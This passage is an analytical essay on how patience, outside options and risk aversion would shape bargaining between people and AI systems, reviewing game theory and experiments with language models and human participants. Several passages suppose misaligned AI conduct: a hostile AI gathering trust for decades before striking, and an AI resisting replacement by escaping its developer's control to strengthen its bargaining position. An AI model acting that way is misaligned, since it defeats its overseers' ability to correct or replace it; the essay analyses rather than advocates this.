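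The principle also limits what people can gain from their own outside options. Suppose a neighbour offers to buy the farm and the plant for 15. If bargaining with the patient enterprise would get the landowners 19, the neighbour's offer doesn't help them. An offer of 30 would raise what they get from the enterprise to 30. Each further unit the neighbour offered would raise their payoff by a full unit, until the neighbour offered more than the enterprise was willing to pay. A unit of fallback is therefore worth *a* to people if they have it during the talks, nothing if it belongs to an outside option worth less than they would get by bargaining without it, and a full unit if that option is worth more.

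Even a modest outside option can improve the deal people get from a more patient opponent, because bargaining alone would leave them with little more than their inside option. If the two sides were equally patient, the landowners would get 55 by bargaining, so the neighbour's offer of 30 would not improve their deal.

### Objections to the principle

The argument depends on when a side can leave. In the standard model, a side can leave only after refusing an offer, which gives the other side a last chance to improve its terms. Binmore and colleagues report that Avner Shaked changed this so that a player could also leave after the opponent's refusal, as traders might when they make binding deals quickly by telephone. A player can then present an offer as final. Shaked found some equilibria in which the other side believes this and others in which it doesn't, so the model no longer gives a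 single answer. Software agents that can make a deal with someone else within seconds may be more like his traders than like people sitting around a table. Binmore and colleagues also worry that John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten reached very different conclusions about outside options, though their model isn't strictly comparable.

The outside option can be another person who also wants to bargain. *Bargaining Foundations for the Outside Option Principle* studies a seller facing two buyers who value the good differently. If they value it at 100 and 40 and everyone is very patient, the principle predicts a price of 50. The paper finds support for that price if players ignore any history that doesn't affect their present situation. If they can respond to the whole history, any price from 50 to 100 is possible, so in this example the principle predicts the lowest price the seller could get.

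With more than two parties, groups can also threaten to leave. In *Nash Bargaining in Coalitional Games*, Vohra and Ray (2025) subtract each individual's disagreement payoff from their share, as Nash did, but for groups they only require that the deal give each group at least what it could make on its own. Suppose three landowners have 90 to divide, and each would get nothing alone. If two of them could make 50 without the third, the deal would still be an equal split, because that already gives those two 60. If they could make 70, they would have to get 70, and the third would get 20.

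### What people do with their fallbacks

*An outside option experiment* (Binmore, Shaked and Sutton, 1989) tested the principle with people who bargained by alternating offers. It compared the principle with the conventional method, which treats an outside option as a disagreement payoff and subtracts it from the total before dividing the rest. Suppose two equally patient people are dividing 100, and one of them could leave and take 40. The conventional method predicts that she gets 70, while the principle predicts about 50. If she could take 60 elsewhere, the predictions are 80 and 60. In the experiment, the principle performed well compared with the conventional method.

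This is good evidence against subtracting outside options automatically, but weaker evidence that the subjects reasoned strategically. People who liked equal splits, and insisted on more only when they could get more elsewhere, would have reached almost the same agreements. Economists call this pattern *deal-me-out*, in which bargainers choose the most equal deal that leaves both sides at least as well off as their fallbacks.

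Navarro and Veszteg (2020), in *On the empirical validity of axioms in unstructured bargaining*, found the same pattern in bargaining with no fixed order of offers. Their 210 participants, in Paris and Tokyo, ran imaginary chicken farms and earned real money from the eggs. Each pair had five minutes to divide 150 hens by exchanging messages and proposals. The farms differed in how many eggs each hen laid, how heavily large producers were taxed, and how many hens each farmer would get if they failed to agree. Deal-me-out came closest to the agreements on average, and Nash's solution predicted them poorly.

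The participants' behaviour fitted efficiency, symmetry and independence, but not scale invariance. If one farmer's hens lay twice as many eggs and there are no taxes, only the scale of her earnings changes, so Nash's solution divides the hens as before. Participants tended to aim for equal earnings instead. Equal earnings were the most common result overall, and some people accepted them even when they would have earned more without a deal. They rarely did so when it meant giving up 62% or more of their fallback.

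In *The effects of bargaining institution and the 50–50 norm* (Anbarci and Feltovich, 2017), participants earned their disagreement payoffs instead of being assigned them. About a quarter of the time, one side's payoff without a deal was more than half of the total. People still made less use of a strong position than theory predicts. Among people, then, an extra unit of fallback seems to gain a side less than the half unit that the formula gives with equal weights. The reason may be a shared preference for equal splits, which protects people with poor fallbacks. They couldn't count on that protection against an AI that didn't share the preference.

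### Risk aversion

A side that dislikes risk gets less under Nash's solution, even if it is as patient as the other side and has an equally good fallback. A *risk-averse* person prefers a certain 50 to an even chance of 100 or nothing, while a *risk-neutral* one is indifferent between them. Suppose that people get utility x^ρ from a payoff of x, where a ρ below 1 means that they are risk-averse. If the AI side is risk-neutral, both fallbacks are zero and the weights are equal, Nash's solution maximises

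x^ρ × (S − x)

The maximum is where ρ × (S − x) = x, so

human share = ρ / (1 + ρ)

People get half of the total if they are risk-neutral (ρ = 1), one third if ρ = 0.5, and one fifth if ρ = 0.25.

The loss arises because people will accept less risk than the AI side to hold out for more. Suppose the two sides are dividing 100 and each has an offer of 50. To get 51 instead, a risk-neutral AI side would accept up to a 2% chance that the talks collapse. People with ρ = 0.5 would accept only about 1%, so the AI side can push for a larger share. Once people's share falls to a third, each side would accept a risk of about 1.5% for one more unit, and neither can push the other any further. In Rasmusen's model of breakdown, the more risk-averse player also gets the smaller share.

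Unequal weights make this worse. If the AI side has a weight of 0.9, people with ρ = 0.5 get about 5% of the total, compared with 10% if they were risk-neutral. The effect would favour people if the AI side were risk-averse instead, for example because its developers had trained it to be. With equal weights and ρ = 0.5 for the AI side, risk-neutral people would get two thirds of the total.

These results assume that the payoffs from the deal are certain. Alvin Roth and Uriel Rothblum showed that a risk-averse side can sometimes get better terms when those payoffs are uncertain. For instance, if the landowners' payment depended on whether the enterprise's project succeeded, the enterprise might have to offer them more to get them to sign.

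Risk aversion also makes a secure fallback more valuable. In the earlier case, where the total is 100 and the AI's fallback is 60, we can subtract both fallbacks in full.

| a | d_H | Payoff of risk-neutral people | Payoff of people with ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 | 25 | 23.6 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 20 | 13.3 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 13 | 12.8 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 4 | 2.1 |

When people have a fallback of 10, risk aversion lowers their payoff very little, because they would no longer be left with nothing if the talks failed. Without a fallback, it lowers their payoff by a third at equal weights and by almost half at a weight of 0.9. For risk-neutral people, the fallback adds 5 or 9 to the final payoff, depending on the weight. For risk-averse people, it adds a little more than 10 at both weights, which is more than they would receive from it if the talks failed.

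## Whether AI systems would be more patient than humans

The examples so far have used annual discount rates of 1%, 0.5% or 0.05% for the AI system and 4% or 5% for people. Those low rates for the AI system are assumptions, and the division of the surplus depends heavily on them. If people discount at 5% and the AI system at 50%, people get about 91% of the surplus.

### Reasons to expect patience

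The usual argument that AI systems would be more patient than humans is based on lifespan. Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, points out that a digital system has no natural lifespan because a backup can restore it. Most of its existence would lie in the future, so he expects it to give future outcomes far more weight than a person would. The computer scientist Yampolskiy, in *A rogue superintelligence could wait decades before striking*, describes a hostile AI that spends decades gathering resources and trust until people depend on it for infrastructure and security.

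Mortality explains only a small part of human impatience, though. A forty-year-old in a rich country has roughly a 0.2% chance of dying within a year, so removing that risk would lower a discount rate of 5% to about 4.8%. Most of the rest comes from bills, temptation and the expectation of being richer later. Yampolskiy's scenario also doesn't require a low discount rate. An AI that discounted the future at 20% a year would still prefer to wait if its power grew by 30% a year.

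Copies and backups lower the cost of waiting more directly. An AI system could suspend itself for the cost of storing a file, or leave one copy to negotiate while others earned money elsewhere. It would then avoid most of the fixed costs, such as food and rent, that people have to pay while they wait.

The strongest reason to expect patience is that some goals, unlike a long life, make an agent care about the distant future. Suppose an AI wants to use as much of the Sun's energy as possible and doesn't mind when. The Sun will shine for about another five billion years, so if the AI starts a year later, it loses one five-billionth of the total, equivalent to a discount rate of 0.00000002% a year. If it bargained with people who discount at 5%, they would get about four billionths of the surplus, which in the land case is 200 dollars out of 50 billion. An AI that wanted distant galaxies would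 be similarly patient, because the expansion of the universe carries only a tiny fraction of them out of reach each year.

This calculation assumes that nothing else can go wrong during the year. If the AI also faces a 1% yearly chance that someone stops it for good, waiting a year reduces its expected payoff by about 1%, which is fifty million times the loss from sunlight. People's share would then be about 17%. The effective discount rate of an AI with very long-term goals therefore depends almost entirely on how secure the AI is.

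An AI could also have short-term goals and keep them. If it values results today far more than results next year, it has no reason to make itself more patient, because that would give it fewer results today. Greater intelligence would make it better at achieving its short-term goals.

### Replacement, rivals and short tasks

AI systems today are not secure in this sense, because developers replace them quickly. For *EconEvals*, a set of tests of how language models make economic decisions, Fish, Shephard and colleagues (2025) questioned Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro between December 2024 and March 2025. They had to leave it out of a follow-up test in January 2026 because Google had already deprecated it. The three Anthropic Sonnet models they tested have version dates of October 2024, May 2025 and September 2025. A developer that keeps a withdrawn model's weights could run it again, but the model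 can't make deals until then.

These dates are too few to estimate a risk precisely, but they make a replacement hazard of 100% a year a reasonable example. That figure is a rate, not a probability, so an AI that faced it would last one year on average and have about a 37% chance of lasting longer.

Suppose an AI with a discount rate of 0.5% faces this hazard and doesn't care what happens after its replacement. Its effective discount rate is then 100.5%. People discount at 5% and can make the same deal with its successor, so their share of the surplus is 100.5 / 105.5, or about 95%. In the land case, the landowners would get about $68 billion in total, compared with about $25 billion without the hazard.

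The result reverses if the AI expects its successor to share its goals. It then loses nothing by being replaced, because the successor will finish the negotiation and use the proceeds the same way. Its effective rate falls back to 0.5%, and people get 9%. In intermediate cases, the AI values a dollar that goes to its successor at s, compared with 1 for a dollar of its own. If replaced, it loses only a fraction 1 − s of what it was bargaining for, so its effective rate is 0.5% + (1 − s) × 100%.

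| What happens when the AI is replaced | AI side's effective rate | Human share |
|---|---|---|
| Successor has unrelated goals | 100.5% | 95% |
| AI values successor's gains at 90% of its own | 10.5% | 68% |
| AI values successor's gains at 99% of its own | 1.5% | 23% |
| Successor fully shares its goals | 0.5% | 9% |

Even a 10% loss from replacement would leave people with about two thirds of the surplus, so an AI would be a patient bargainer only if its successors shared its goals very closely. Developers use similar methods from one model to the next, but the results can differ. Fish and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro chose between present and future money as if the yearly interest rate were 5.4%, and Gemini 3 Pro Preview as if it were 11.3%. In another test, the models had to balance a company's revenue against equal pay for its workers, and the newer model favoured revenue much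 more. Choices like these are weak evidence about goals, but they give an AI little reason to assume that the next model will share its own.

The 95% also depends on people being able to bargain with the successor. If replacement ended the opportunity for both sides, it would be a breakdown risk for both, and people would get about 49%. An AI that feared replacement might also try to prevent it. If it could lower the hazard of replacement from 100% to 1% a year, for example by escaping its developer's control, people's share would fall from 95% to 23%.

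Being shut down, or having a rival that may make the deal first, has the same effect as being replaced by a system with other goals. Thompson considers a case in which many powerful AIs have tenuous claims to the same human-owned resources, and each gets only one chance to take them. Such an AI could have no long-term stake in what people own, even if it lived forever.

Training may also produce impatience. Developers mostly reward models for tasks that end within minutes or hours, and results that appear years later rarely affect the reward. A system trained this way could come to care only about finishing its current task. If it had to get a contract signed by the end of the session, such a system would concede a great deal to get the signature. This reason for impatience should weaken as developers train models on longer projects.

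This hazard weakens an AI's bargaining position only if the AI bargains for itself. Today's negotiating software bargains for a company, and when the company replaces the model, the new one takes over the same talks and the company loses nothing.

### If both sides can borrow and lend

A more general objection to the argument from patience goes back to the economist Irving Fisher's work on interest. Suppose a landowner has a private discount rate of 10%. If she can't borrow, she would rather have $95 today than $104 in a year. But if she can borrow at 4%, she does better by choosing the $104, borrowing $100 against it and spending that now. Anyone who can borrow at 4% should treat $104 next year as worth $100 today, however much they want the money now.

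The same holds for a very patient AI. With a private rate of 0.5%, it would wait a year for $101 if it had no other use for the $100. But it can lend the $100 at the market rate of 4% and have $104 after a year. Both sides therefore discount money at 4%, and they split the surplus equally. Their private rates still affect when they spend the money, and so who grows rich over time, but not how they divide the surplus.

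The level of the market rate doesn't change that split. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) models an economy in which people expect AI to take over all human labour at some unknown date. Households that own more capital on that date will control more of the AI labour, so people want a higher return to lend money instead of buying capital. In the baseline cases, the one-year interest rate rises to between 10% and 16%, compared with about 3% without this competition for capital. If both sides could borrow and lend at 12%, delay would cost each of them three times as much as at 4%, but the higher rate would give neither side an advantage.

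Free borrowing is a strong assumption. A landowner who needs money during the talks would have to borrow against a deal she hasn't signed, and a lender will charge more interest because the talks might fail. If the landowners pay 12% and the enterprise can borrow and lend at 4%, the landowners get only a quarter of the surplus. People with savings are better off because they can live on those instead of borrowing. So in monetary deals, how much people lose to a patient AI depends largely on their access to cheap credit.

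An AI might have even more trouble borrowing. If it has no legal standing, a court won't enforce its debts. If it faces a replacement hazard of 100% a year and its debts disappear with it, a lender who wants to earn 4% on average would have to charge about 183% on a one-year loan. Such an AI can't cheaply borrow against next year's money to spend before it is replaced. The replacement hazard can still give people an advantage in a monetary deal if the AI can't borrow.

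Some things that people and AIs might bargain over have no market. A community can't borrow ten years of safety now and repay them later with interest, and a government that gives up control over its army for a decade may be unable to buy it back. For these goods, each side's discount rate matters again. If people discount political control at 5% and the AI at 0.5%, people's share is back to 9%. People might be more patient about survival and self-government than about money, because they care about their children and grandchildren. If they discounted these goods at 1%, their share would be a third.

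The objection is therefore strongest for ordinary commercial deals between parties with good credit and weakest for the deals that would matter most to people.

### What language models choose

Researchers have tried to measure the patience of language models by asking them to choose between less money now and more money later. Fish and colleagues asked 16 models, released between May 2024 and November 2025, to choose for a user between $100 immediately and a larger sum in a month, six months, a year or five years. They asked each question 20 times, reversing the order of the options in half of the trials, and calculated the yearly interest rate that best fitted each model's choices. The rates ranged from 3.8% to 11.4%.

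The last column below applies Rubinstein's formula to these overall rates, on the assumption that people discount at 5%.

| Model | Overall rate | Rate over one month | Rate over five years | Human share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 3.8% | 4.4% | 3.9% | 43% |
| GPT-5 | 4.9% | 5.4% | 4.9% | 49% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 5.3% | 5.8% | 5.8% | 51% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 11.3% | 24.8% | 9.0% | 69% |
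| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11.4% | 12.2% | 12.6% | 70% |

If these rates carried over to bargaining, the models' patience would give them little advantage over people. The models' choices were also fairly consistent. On a scale where 1 means a single interest rate explains every choice, all but one of the models scored at least 0.80, and newer models tended to score higher. When Fish and colleagues added one of 36 names for the user, the name had no significant effect on the result.

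However, a model's consistent answers may not reflect its own preferences. The models were choosing for a user, and rates of around 5% look like ordinary financial advice. In one trial, Gemini 3 Pro Preview chose $100 now over $105 in a month, explaining that for most users the extra $5 wouldn't be worth the wait. When Fish and colleagues told 15 models which interest rate the user wanted, the models followed it at least 94% of the time. A model acting as a delegate could therefore be about as patient as its owner asked it to be. Fish and colleagues treat their scores mainly as a way to compare models, and leave open how well the exact rates apply to other situations.

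Another set of questions gave very different rates. Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, used a questionnaire of 27 choices that psychologists developed for people. It assumes *hyperbolic* discounting, in which a reward that arrives after some number of days has a present value of

reward / (1 + k × days)

A higher k means less patience. People in an earlier study had a k of about 0.013, while a Claude model and a Gemini model each had 0.0016. Two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, had 0.0025 and 0.0016. At these values, $100 in a year is worth about $17 today to the people and $52 to $63 to the models. The models look far more patient than the people, but far less patient than models did in *EconEvals*, where $100 in a year was worth about $95 today to GPT-5.

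The two Qwen models gave almost the opposite result when the researchers changed the method. They varied the later reward, up to 20 times the immediate one, to find the point where each model switched its choice. The median k was now 0.018 for the smaller model and 0.057 for the larger one, which would make both less patient than people. The larger model had a switching point in only 8 of the 27 questions.

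Some individual answers are hard to describe as preferences. When the researchers asked Qwen3-4B to reason before answering, it chose $31 today over $620 in a week. In the role of a heroin patient, it chose $47 today over $924 in 160 days, but switched to the later payment at $925. Its explanation supported taking the money today in both cases.

Larger models did better on a different test, which Rios-Sialer and colleagues gave to 30 models. It offered a choice between $20,000 in six months and at least $100,000 in ten years, and some versions set a deadline of one to five years, which only the smaller payment could meet. A newer version of Qwen3-4B still chose the larger payment about half the time, mostly by picking whichever option came first. Several leading models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, chose the payment that met the deadline in at least 95% of cases. Their choices show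 that they can reason about deadlines, which an AI would need to do to bargain well, but not how much they would mind waiting.

In *Artificial Finance*, Erdem and Pobbathi Ashok (2025) used open questions to ask seven models how much money in one year, and how much in ten, would be as good as $100 today. They compared the answers with a survey of people in 53 countries. The median model asked for $105 after one year and $259 after ten. In the pooled data, which consist mostly of countries, the medians were $200 and $1,000. The models again look much more patient than people, but their implied discount rate rises from 5% a year over one year to about 10% a year over ten, whereas human discount rates usually fall as the delay gets longer.

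Erdem and Pobbathi Ashok also report a yearly discount factor above 1 for four models, which would mean that they valued later money more than the same amount today. This is hard to reconcile with the median answers in the same paper. No model's median request was above $110 after one year or below $150 after ten, and by the paper's formula those limits imply a factor of at most about 0.97.

Other studies differ on whether models discount delayed rewards in a regular way. *Utility Engineering* (2025) offered models $1,000 now or some multiple of it after a number of months. GPT-4o's choices closely fitted a hyperbolic curve, and such curves fitted better as models got larger. But the main analysis excluded models whose answers didn't form a consistent curve, so it can't show how common consistent discounting is. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) found that most of the models it tested, including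 some that reason before answering, lacked the expected pattern of being more willing to wait when the premium is higher and less willing when the delay is longer.

If large models do discount hyperbolically, they could be less patient in bargaining than their concern for the distant future suggests. With a k of 0.0016, a year's delay that starts today reduces a reward's value by 37%, but one that starts in ten years reduces it by only about 8%. A bargainer who refuses an offer always faces a delay that starts today, so the steeper rate applies. An AI that could bind its future self would have a reason to hold that self to the lower rate, and might then become more patient over time.

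A more basic weakness of all these tests is that the models received no money and didn't have to wait, so impatience had no consequences for them. Most of the tests also consisted of single questions, whereas a negotiation can go on for many rounds. *Delay-of-Gratification as a Multi-Agent Survival Micro-benchmark for Long-Horizon LLMs* (2026) tries to narrow that gap by adapting the marshmallow experiments, in which children could have a larger treat if they waited. In its version, groups of models decide minute by minute whether to keep waiting.

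People can also change how patient a model appears. In *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025) found that two reasoning models, DeepSeek-Reasoner and grok-3-mini, chose later rewards when the prompt encouraged them to think about the future. Rios-Sialer and colleagues changed Qwen3-4B's internal activity instead of its prompt. At one setting, this multiplied the odds of a long-term answer over a short-term one by about 3.4. Stronger changes made the model's writing worse.

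## What experiments with people and language models show

Bargaining experiments test the effect of patience more directly than asking people to choose between $100 now and a larger sum later. Economists have run these experiments since the 1980s, with people making offers to each other over real money. More recently, researchers have had language models play similar games.

### People who had to wait for their money

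In 1989, Jack Ochs and Alvin Roth imitated the cost of delay by shrinking the payoffs after each refusal, at a rate that could differ between the two players. Like other early experiments, theirs didn't make anyone wait. *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?* (Fu, Hanaki and Wang, 2026) reports that people in that experiment did not divide the money as selfish players would. Those who made the first offer had an advantage, but the refusals and counteroffers suggested that people also cared about fairness.

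A later experiment by Paola Manzini used real delays. An agreement in the first round paid out the next day, and one in the second round paid out a month later. Manzini measured each player's discount factor and gave this information to the player making the first offer, who could have demanded more from an impatient opponent. The offers were almost unrelated to this information.

Kim and colleagues gave people different delays instead of measuring their patience. They had 348 students at the University of California, Irvine, divide $50 in pairs, ten times each. The bargaining took place in a single session. In the main treatment, each refusal postponed one player's money by a week and the other's by a month, and both players knew this. After each refusal there was also a 25% chance that the game would end with nothing for either player.

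The players with weekly delays demanded 54.1% on average when they made the first offer, and those with monthly delays demanded 52.1%. The gap grew to about three percentage points in the last five games. Around half of all first offers were equal splits.

The gap of two or three points is larger than Rubinstein's model predicts at ordinary discount rates. In the model, the shared risk of breakdown, here 25% per refusal, matters far more than an extra three weeks' wait. If everyone discounts at 5% a year, the model predicts demands of about 57.5% and 56.9%. The discount rate would have to be about 20% to produce a gap of two points. The experiment therefore supports the direction of the patience effect, but it can't show how large the effect would be in talks that are unlikely to break down.

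Much of the impatience seems to have come from wanting money the same day. When Kim and colleagues postponed every payment by an extra week, including payments for immediate agreements, both groups demanded 53.2% on average and the difference was no longer significant. In another treatment, each refusal delayed both players' payments by a week, but one player had to wait an extra week in any case. That player demanded more, 53.3% against 51.9%, perhaps because they couldn't get money that day and so were less tempted to settle. The evidence isn't entirely consistent, since the advantage of weekly over monthly players reappeared under the extra delay among those who demanded more than half. Still, it fits the earlier point that savings strengthen people's position.

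Real markets also provide some evidence. Matthew Backus and co-authors studied over 25 million negotiations on eBay, where a buyer can propose a lower price and the seller can respond with a counteroffer. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) reports that the study found more patient buyers paid less. But the study did not assign buyers their patience, so the more patient buyers may have paid less because they knew more about prices or wanted the item less. Kim and colleagues consider such field evidence only weakly favourable to the theory.

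### Language models with assigned discount factors

In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) ran the largest test of patience among language models, with 9,840 negotiations between models playing a retailer and its supplier. The product costs 30 to make and sells for 60. The retailer knows whether demand will be high or low, but the supplier doesn't. They take turns proposing a quantity and a total payment for up to ten rounds, and both get nothing if they fail to agree.

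Each model's prompt included both sides' discount factors. In one setting the buyer's factor was 0.9 and the seller's was 0.4, and another setting reversed the two. Liang and Xu compared the results with an equilibrium that allows for the buyer's private information.

The researchers tested nine models, three each from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. In 2,160 of the negotiations, the models bargained against copies of themselves. The table shows the buyer's share of the surplus for these negotiations and for two other sets of pairings.

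| Who bargained | Buyer's share, buyer more patient | Buyer's share, seller more patient | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium prediction | 91% | 13% | 78 points |
| Nine models, each against itself | 70.9% | 40.2% | 31 points |
| Top models of different companies | 80.6% | 46.1% | 35 points |
| GPT-5.2 and GPT-5 mini, in all combinations | about 67% | about 26% | about 41 points |

Patience shifted the division in the predicted direction, but by only two fifths to just over half of the predicted amount. Impatient sides got much more than the theory allows.

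That extra share is worth less than it seems, because the models were slow to agree. They took an average of three rounds, while the equilibrium predicts one or two. At a discount factor of 0.4, a payoff in the third round keeps only 16% of its value, so for an impatient buyer, 40% of the surplus in that round is worth about as much as 6% in the first. The buyer would have done better to accept 13% in the first round. The models may have ignored the discount because it was only a number in their instructions.

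Liang and Xu describe the results as a pull towards equal division, and all nine models did moderate the predicted extremes. But some models' average splits were far from equal. When Alibaba's Qwen3-Max bargained against itself, the buyer got an average of 91.4% over four combinations of discount factors, compared with about 43% under Rubinstein's formula. The seller was more patient in two of those combinations and equally patient in a third. OpenAI's three models favoured the seller, giving buyers about 40%. A model that habitually favours one role will respond too weakly to differences in patience, even if it has no tendency towards equal division.

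The discount factors also explain less of the variation in buyers' shares than the paper's headline figure of 90% suggests. That figure is their portion of the variation explained by the experiment's main design variables, which together explain only about 15% of the total. Most of the variation comes from differences between particular models and from chance differences between negotiations.

Smaller models can fail to respond to bargaining power. Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Rationalis?*, studied bargaining over a house worth $225,000 to the seller and $235,000 to the buyer. People typically settled at $230,000. Four small OpenAI models bargained against copies of themselves, and two of them typically settled at $225,000, which left the seller with no gain. The researchers then varied each side's time pressure and fallback. GPT-4o mini still typically settled at $225,000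 whether the seller was in a strong or a weak position, while GPT-4.1 nano settled at $235,000 in both cases. These models neither tended towards an equal split nor responded much to patience. They are weaker than most of the models that Liang and Xu tested, so the difference between the two studies' results may partly reflect ability.

### Real and assigned patience

In Rubinstein's game, one discount factor determines both what a side loses by waiting and how hard it bargains. A side that bargains through an agent can separate the two. Suppose a company loses 30% of a deal's value with each round of delay, so its true discount factor is 0.7. It could tell its agent to bargain as though the factor were 0.9. Liang and Xu call the true factor *economic patience* and the assigned one *strategic patience*.

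In theory, a side can gain by exaggerating its patience. Against an opponent with a discount factor of 0.9, Rubinstein's formula gives a side with a factor of 0.7 about 23% of the surplus, averaged over who goes first. If the opponent believes that this side's factor is also 0.9, its share rises to 50%. The side loses nothing by exaggerating as long as the two sides agree at once.

The models' delays made it harder to choose which discount factor to give an agent. Liang and Xu gave agents a factor of 0.4, 0.7 or 0.9 and calculated what their owners would have earned at the true cost of delay. When the true factor was 0.7, seven of the nine models earned more as sellers if given 0.9. As buyers, three models did best with a factor above the true one, two with a factor below it, and four with the true factor. When the true factor was 0.9, every seller did best with it, but five of the nine buyers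 did better with a lower one. Two sides with a factor of 0.9 took longer to agree, and the loss from delay may have outweighed any gain from bargaining harder.

The experimental setup gave exaggeration an unusual advantage, because the prompt also presented the false figure to the opponent as a fact. A real opponent would have reason to doubt it. The opponent could also exaggerate in return, a case that Liang and Xu leave for future work.

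Some models bargain more patiently than others under the same instructions. When GPT-5.2 sold to the weaker GPT-5 mini, it held out longer and left the buyer only 35.2% of the surplus. When they switched roles, GPT-5.2 got 52.3% as the buyer. Bergemann and colleagues found a similar pattern in 15,000 negotiations among five leading models. The most successful approach was to open with an aggressive offer, concede gradually and keep negotiating, which was associated with larger shares and more completed deals. Bargaining this way doesn't imply a low discount rate, and more capable models may simply be better at it.

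In *Project Deal*, a demonstration by the AI company Anthropic, agents based on its Claude models traded employees' real belongings without a person directing each trade. Liang and Xu report that the more capable agents sold for more and bought for less. Their own results suggest this advantage may not hold between models from different companies. Qwen3-Max, the most capable of the three Alibaba models, kept only 27.3% of the surplus when it sold to the top models from OpenAI and Google.

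Training can make a model more or less likely to hold out for a better deal. Bergemann and colleagues first trained two small Qwen3 models to imitate example negotiations, which roughly doubled their share of the surplus but led to fewer deals. They then used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for its results, and the models made more deals again but lost part of the gain in surplus. The reward did not distinguish between walking away from a bad deal and accepting one. This fits the earlier suggestion that training on short tasks can make a model accept deals too readily, though developers could correct that by changing the reward.

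### People bargaining with GPT-5.4

None of these negotiations was between a person and a model. Fu and colleagues studied that case with 78 participants at the University of Osaka. Each participant played ten games. One group of 26 bargained with other people, and the rest bargained with GPT-5.4. The three-stage game copied one of Ochs and Roth's versions. The players divided 100 points, and the discount factor was 0.6 for the first player and 0.4 for the second.

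We can find what selfish players would do by starting at the end:

- In the third stage, the first player makes the last offer. The second would get nothing by refusing, so the first player can keep all 100.
- In the second stage, the second player makes the offer. The first could refuse and get 100 one stage later, which is worth 60. The second player therefore has to offer 60 and keeps 40.
- In the first stage, the first player makes the offer. The second could refuse and get 40 one stage later, which is worth 16. The first player therefore offers 16 and keeps 84.

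Hardly anyone offered as little as the theory predicts. People offered an average of 41.7 points to other people and 38.2 to GPT-5.4. The model also offered more than the theory predicts, with exactly 40 points in 253 of its 260 opening offers.

GPT-5.4 usually gave up points when it refused an offer. Its counteroffers kept about 42 points for itself, which a discount factor of 0.4 reduces to about 17, usually less than the offer it had just refused. People often did the same. A selfish player would never do this, though a player who wanted to punish an unfair offer might.

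People earned about 46 points a game against GPT-5.4 and 45 against each other, averaged over the two roles. However, the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of patience, because the more patient player always made both the first offer and the last. If the discount factors had been swapped, the first player's predicted payoff would still have been 64 points, so most of that player's predicted advantage came from the order of moves.

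As people gained experience during the experiment, they offered less. They also became more willing to accept less than half, and in the later games they accepted nearly all of the model's unequal offers. The tendency towards equal division may therefore weaken in longer relationships, as people get used to dealing with AI systems.

Whether people accept an AI's offer also depends on who benefits from its earnings. In two treatments, people accepted 86% of GPT-5.4's unequal offers when its points could never become anyone's money, and almost 98% when the points could go to another participant. This suggests that they were reluctant to hurt a person by refusing. Neither treatment tested an AI that keeps its earnings for its own purposes.

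### Bargaining in groups of three

Members of a group can leave someone out of a deal, which is impossible when only two people bargain. *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri, 2026) studies how people treat a supposed AI in this situation. The analysis covers 2,234 participants in 776 groups of three. Each group divided 12 points in each of ten rounds, and any two members could make a deal without the third. The screen labelled each opponent as human or AI, but all the players were people.

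In mixed groups, players with the AI label earned about 18% less per round than those with the human label (73 pence against 88). They were part of the final deal in 83.5% of rounds, compared with 88.2% for players with the human label. Most of the earnings gap came from smaller payoffs in the deals that included them. The gap was larger when two of the three players had the human label, and it showed little sign of narrowing over the ten rounds.

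The label reduced players' payoffs by about as much when the instructions described the AI as a delegate for a person. People who use an agent to make up for their own slow replies or impatience could therefore lose some of the benefit when bargaining with other people, if those people treat agents worse. The experiment doesn't show how an AI would treat someone else's agent.

*Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared how people and AI models bargain in groups of three. The players traded coloured chips that were worth different amounts to different players. The study included 216 people, two language models from 2024 (GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro) and simple programs that updated their estimates of the others' values and proposed whatever trade would gain them the most. Each group contained only one kind of player.

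In the medium-difficulty version, people achieved 59% of the possible gains, and language models achieved up to 62%. The language models proposed cautious trades that gave the other players a good deal, and these were usually accepted. People's proposals looked fairer but were refused more often. The simple programs did best, with up to 80% of the possible gains, even though other copies of the program often refused their self-interested proposals. The copies would not refuse a profitable trade because it was unfair. People might have refused more often, but the study had no mixed groups to test this.

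### What a selfish AI would have to offer

In the land case, the formula gives people a bargaining weight of 9%, using discount rates of 5% for people and 0.5% for the AI system. In Liang and Xu's self-play negotiations, patience had about 39% of the effect that the theory predicted. If the same held in the land case, and the shortfall moved the outcome towards an equal split, people's weight would be about 34%. The landowners would then get 37 billion dollars in total instead of 24.5 billion.

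But these models, like those that answered the questionnaires, had nothing at stake. An AI system with its own plans for the money would give up 12.5 billion dollars by dividing the surplus this way, so it would have a strong reason to stop unless it valued fairness for its own sake.

It might still offer people more than the formula predicts if it expected them to refuse a bad deal. The Osaka experiment suggests that such expectations matter. People offered 38 points to a model that couldn't keep them, only 3.5 fewer than they offered to another person and far more than the predicted 16. Concern for the other side's income can't explain much of that. Habit may explain some of it, but fear of a refusal probably does too.

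How much protection people would get depends on how often they would refuse. Suppose a selfish AI played the first role in the Osaka game and got nothing after a refusal. An offer of 40 points would leave it with 60, and people accepted offers of about that size 86% of the time, so it would earn about 52 on average. An offer of 16 would leave it with 84, so it would earn more on average if at least 62% of people accepted. GPT-5.4 offered 16 only once, so the experiment can't show whether that many would.

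Punishing an unfair offer by refusing it would also have cost only sixteen points, worth 640 yen, or about four dollars. In the land case, landowners who refused 9% of the surplus would give up 4.5 billion dollars. Some might still refuse, especially since they could go on living from the farm and the power plant. People without a fallback would find it much harder to refuse.

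## Force, threats and the two effects of AI patience

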